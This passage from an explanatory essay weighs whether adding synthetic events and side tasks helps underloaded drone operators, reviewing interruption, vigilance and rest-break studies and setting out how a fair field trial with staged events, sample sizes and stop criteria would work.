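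People learn to cope with interruptions. *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance in interrupted and uninterrupted multistep* (Radović, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 89 students who did a five-step task, which the computer sometimes interrupted with a few seconds of letter sorting. Students interrupted 24 times during the session got the step after an interruption wrong 13.7 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for those interrupted 214 times.

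The students with more interruptions made fewer errors per interruption but more errors in total, since 4 percent of 214 interruptions is about nine errors and 13.7 percent of 24 is about three. A designer who looked only at the error rates might conclude that operators will get used to frequent extra tasks, and miss the higher total.

They were also slower when nothing interrupted them, taking 1,456 milliseconds per step against 1,048. Part of this gap came from practice, but they were still 16 percent slower when Radović and colleagues compared only the first 24 uninterrupted tasks in each group. This is probably because people who expect an interruption keep preparing for it. That readiness might help an operator who would otherwise be reading her phone, but it would slow her routine work.

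Radović and colleagues also cite counts of up to 23 interruptions an hour for intensive and emergency care staff, and an observational study in which each additional interruption raised the chance of a medication error. Wilkinson's 40 artificial signals an hour would interrupt a drone operator nearly twice as often. However, nurses are busy, and so were the students in these experiments, none of whom had spent three hours with nothing to do.

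### Two minutes away from four drones

Longer interruptions can cause worse problems than a skipped step. Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had nine students supervise four simulated drones for 35 minutes. Six times, the students had to go to the next room and find places on an online map for about two minutes. When they came back, they dealt with the current situation and then reported what had happened while they were away. Students with no special help reported 75 percent of the critical events, even though a message log on their screen highlighted those events in red.

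An operator with side work in another window is less cut off than someone in another room, so 75 percent is probably too pessimistic for her. As a rough guide, suppose side work takes up 12 minutes of every hour, in two-minute pieces. A fifth of all events will happen during it, and if she misses a quarter of those, the side work makes her miss 5 percent of all events. It has to prevent more misses than that in the other 48 minutes to reduce her total.

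The rest of the students had a timeline that marked past events with icons and showed them on a map. They reported 90 percent of the events, but with so few people this is only a trend. Scott and colleagues also say the timeline significantly improved simple decisions, but the p-value of 0.102 just misses their lenient threshold of 0.1. Several students found the timeline cluttered. The University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations* gives more support for timelines. It reports that an event timeline helped supervisors in a simulated drone mission recover faster and more accurately.

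A timeline would help an operator who has been reading her phone as much as one who has been answering a quiz, so a designer could try it without giving operators any extra work.

Switching between kinds of work takes time, even for someone who never leaves the screen. In a simulated game of capture the flag, people supervising four or eight robots acted faster when they repeated a task than when they chose to switch to a different one. Switching took longer when the robots were more automated, but the number of robots made no difference. Underload is most likely in highly automated systems, so the operators who seem to need extra work most may also be the slowest to switch between it and their drones. Adding more vehicles of the same kind may cause less switching delay than adding a new kind of task.

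Who decides when an operator switches tasks may matter too. *Task switching and single vs multiple alarms for supervisory control* compared showing operators every robot that needed help with showing them one at a time. People performed worse than predicted when the software directed their attention, possibly because they had not chosen to switch. This is a reason to queue image reviews and let the operator start them when she likes. She can't put off synthetic events in the same way, because she couldn't put off a real target.

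### When the extra false reports are worth it

A scheme that uses synthetic events pays for itself if

E × (m₀ − m₁) × M > F × A + R × B

Here E is the number of real events. Operators miss a share m₀ of them without the scheme and a share m₁ with it. F is the number of extra false reports, and R is the number of responses to synthetic events. M, A and B are the costs of one miss, one false report and one response to a synthetic event.

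The detection rates in Wilkinson's listening experiment make a favourable example. At those rates, people would miss 4.8 of 8 real events without artificial signals and 0.8 with them, so the scheme would prevent four misses. It is worth having if the extra false reports and responses together do less harm than four misses.

To put numbers on the other side, suppose the eight events occur in one hour, with 40 synthetic events that take 15 seconds each and ten extra false reports that take a minute each to check. The operator does 20 minutes of extra work to catch four more events, or five minutes per event. For most missions that would be an excellent bargain. It gets much worse if real events are rarer and everything else stays the same:

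| Real events | Misses prevented in 100 hours | Extra work in 100 hours | Extra work per miss prevented | Extra false reports per miss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 an hour | 400 | 33 hours | 5 minutes | 2.5 |
| 1 every 4 hours | 12.5 | 33 hours | 2 hours 40 minutes | 80 |
| 1 every 100 hours | 0.5 | 33 hours | 67 hours | 2,000 |

Sixty-seven hours of work can still be worthwhile if it keeps the operator from missing a drone about to hit a helicopter, especially since the operator would have been idle for much of that time. The 2,000 false reports are harder to accept. A company might tolerate them if checking each one only takes a minute of zooming in, but it couldn't send out 2,000 search parties to find one lost hiker.

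The table probably makes the scheme look better than it is. Some of Wilkinson's gain came from people being more willing to report, and Bergum and Lehr found no gain from their artificial signals. If the scheme cuts misses by 5 percentage points instead of 50, the figures in the last two columns are ten times as large. Target rarity affects professionals too. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found in *Why stop after 20 minutes* that changing how often targets appeared in a simulated baggage-screening task shifted airport screeners' response criterion.

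A designer can reduce the work by injecting four synthetic events an hour instead of 40, but no experiment shows how much of the benefit would remain. When real events are very rare, I expect few schemes of this kind to be worth using unless a miss is catastrophic and a false report has almost no consequences.

The calculation also treats every hour of a shift alike. At Wilkinson's rate, an operator would respond to 320 synthetic events in eight hours. If watching exhausts attention, as the resource-depletion account holds, the events that helped her in the morning could cause misses by the afternoon, which a one-hour trial would not reveal.

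### What happens in an emergency

The participants in Hart's four-hour missions were busy about 11 percent of the time. If an emergency added 45 percentage points to that load, an operator would be busy 56 percent of the time, still below the usual 70 percent ceiling. If a designer had already raised the operator's load to 40 percent, the same emergency would bring it to 85 percent, well above the ceiling.

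When 15-second tasks arrive at random, they wait an average of 19 seconds for an operator who is busy 56 percent of the time and 85 seconds for one who is busy 85 percent of the time. If stress makes every task take 20 percent longer, the first operator is busy 67 percent of the time, but the second would need 102 percent of the time available, so unfinished tasks pile up until the emergency ends.

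If the software drops all 29 points of added work at once, the second operator is back at 56 percent. The software must clear the work itself, because closing twelve leftover images at five seconds each would take her a minute when she has the least time to spare. Hart's participants were better placed in one respect, because most of their 11 percent was work they had made for themselves and could stop doing.

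Adding drones is the worst way to reach 40 percent if an emergency can affect the whole fleet. Raising her load from 11 to 40 percent this way would take a fleet about 3.6 times the original size. The same emergency would then add about 164 percentage points to her load instead of 45, which is more work than any operator can do.

But if the theory of malleable attentional resources is right, an operator who has been idle may do worse at 56 percent than the arithmetic implies. Keeping her busier beforehand could then do more good than harm, provided the extra work stops in time. Nobody seems to have tested this on drone operators facing an unexpected emergency.

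A different approach is to leave the quiet periods alone and give the operator more automated help when her load rises. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser used two experiments with people supervising air and ground vehicles to examine how such help affected their workload, their awareness of the situation and whether they noticed changes. This approach targets the moment when an error is most likely to matter, but it doesn't relieve boredom.

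### Breaks, rotation and shorter watches

A break should help whether the operator is bored or exhausted, while added work should help only if she is bored. Since researchers disagree about whether boredom or exhaustion causes the vigilance decrement, breaks are the safer choice.

Most of the experiments favour rest. Bergum and Lehr's trainees detected more signals with ten-minute breaks. In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) interrupted some people's watch with a complete rest and gave others a different vigilance task, with letters and digits. They concluded that rest was best. Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues (2016), in *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand*, compared continuous watching with a rest and with a temporary switch to a different, demanding task. They report benefits from both the rest and the switch, which supports rotating people between jobs.

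The best length for the break is less clear. Some researchers, including Helton and Russell (2012) in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, doubt that very brief mental breaks restore attention. A few seconds of quiz therefore probably can't replace ten minutes away from the screen. Schumann et al. argue that research on rest breaks still can't answer fundamental questions, despite the many papers published.

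Breaks can also be unnecessary. As a precaution, European Union rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray work. Buser and colleagues had one group of screeners take a ten-minute break after 20 minutes and another work for 60 minutes without one. Neither group got worse over the hour, and breaks made no difference to performance. The task was simulated, however, and Latscha and colleagues did find a small decline among screeners at work.

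Breaks take up staff time. If operators watch for 20 minutes and rest for ten, each console needs one and a half people. If they watch for an hour and rest for ten minutes, it needs about 1.2. But underloaded operators can cover for each other. If two operators each supervise four drones and are busy 10 percent of the time, one could watch all eight and be busy 20 percent of the time while the other rests, and then they could swap. This requires no extra staff or filler tasks, and it gives whoever is on watch more real work.

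This plan depends on permission to fly eight drones per person, and on good handovers. A two-minute handover would take up a tenth of a 20-minute turn but only a thirtieth of an hour-long one. The timeline from Scott and colleagues' experiment could help the incoming operator catch up. The pair also need a rule for emergencies, such as calling the resting operator back as soon as two drones need help.

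Operators take informal breaks anyway, as Hart's distracted participants did while nobody else watched their drones. If a company lets operators leave the console while someone else watches their drones, each person may give less attention in total, but fewer drones may go unwatched.

### What a fair trial would look like

The main outcome should be how many real events operators notice in time, not their scores on quizzes or synthetic events. If real events are too rare to measure this, the researchers will have to stage some, as airports do in covert tests, and include faults that the scheme's software has no information about. Operators should get only the feedback on staged events that they would get on real ones. The researchers should also count false reports.

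The participants should be working operators on shifts of the usual length. Students in a two-hour session don't know the displays as operators do, and they can tolerate a tedious task because it will soon be over. Field research on this scale is possible. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, studied working baggage screeners for four months.

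A test of the scheme should compare three groups of operators. One should work as usual, one should use the scheme, and one should get regular breaks instead. All three need the same staged events. Without the third group, a company could adopt a complicated task-injection system that works no better than regular breaks.

The main measurement should come after the novelty has worn off, since Mkrtchyan and colleagues' students were already paying less attention in their second session. Four weeks seems a sensible minimum, though no study establishes that figure. An additional measurement in week one would show whether the benefit has shrunk by week four, in which case it may keep shrinking.

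### How many people and how many events

If every operator works both with and without the scheme, the number of people needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the improvements. The two constants allow for a 5 percent chance of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. For a medium effect, d = 0.5, this gives 31 people, and a correction for small samples raises it to about 34. The nine-person trial of chimes had only about one chance in four of detecting an effect of that size, so its negative result says little.

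The medium effect size is only a convention. Radović and colleagues based their calculation on an earlier experiment and needed 88 people for 95 percent power. A designer with no earlier experiment should start from the smallest improvement that would justify the scheme. To detect a small effect (d = 0.2), the trial needs about 200 people.

Testing each operator both with and without the scheme takes fewer people than using separate groups, but it can mislead. Colquhoun and Baddeley's experiments suggest that an operator who goes from the scheme back to ordinary work may do badly because the signal rate has changed, which would make the scheme look better than it is. Two separate groups avoid this problem but need about 64 people each. With fewer people, the researchers can vary which condition comes first and leave out data from the first week after each change.

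The trial also needs about 435 staged events under each condition to detect a fall in the miss rate from 10 percent to 5, assuming the events are independent. With 34 operators, that is 13 events each. At one event every two hours, each operator would work 26 hours under each condition. Staging events more often would shorten the trial but make the job busier, so the trial might no longer reproduce the underload it was meant to study.

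Emergencies are even harder to test, because only the first one is a complete surprise. If 34 operators each face one emergency, half of them using the scheme, the comparison is between two groups of 17. That can reliably detect only a very large effect (d around 1), but it is still a worthwhile check for serious harm. The emergency should begin while added work is on the screen, and the researchers should time the operator's first correct action and count the steps she skips.

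The software that withdraws added work needs a separate test, which can run without people. If it handles fifty emergencies without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Thousands of simulated runs would require few resources and narrow the range of plausible failure rates.

### Results that should stop a scheme

The company and the researchers should agree before the trial on which results would end it. Afterwards, people who have spent a year building the software will find reasons to carry on. Any of these should be enough:

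- Operators notice no more staged events than the group working as usual, however well they do on the synthetic ones.
- Detections and false reports rise together, in a job where a false report can get someone hurt.
- Operators act later in the emergency, or skip more steps.
- Breaks work as well and cost less.
- Added work stays on the screen after an emergency starts, or a synthetic event reaches someone who might act on it.

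A trial with 80 percent power will miss a real medium-sized benefit one time in five, so the first rule will sometimes reject a good scheme. That seems acceptable, because the interruptions and false reports are close to certain, and whoever proposes adding them should have to show that they bring a benefit.

A scheme that passes can still fail later, so the company should keep staging a few events each month and compare the results with scores on synthetic events. If synthetic scores rise while detection of staged events stays flat or falls, operators have probably learned to recognise the synthetic ones. Very fast answers to quiz questions or synthetic events suggest that operators are responding out of habit. If operators look at their drones less often between prompts than they did before the scheme began, they may be relying on the prompts.

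Incident reports should record what added work the operator had open when the problem started and how long that work took to disappear. Near misses are especially useful because they will outnumber accidents. If the company withdraws synthetic events, it should watch detection closely for the first few weeks.
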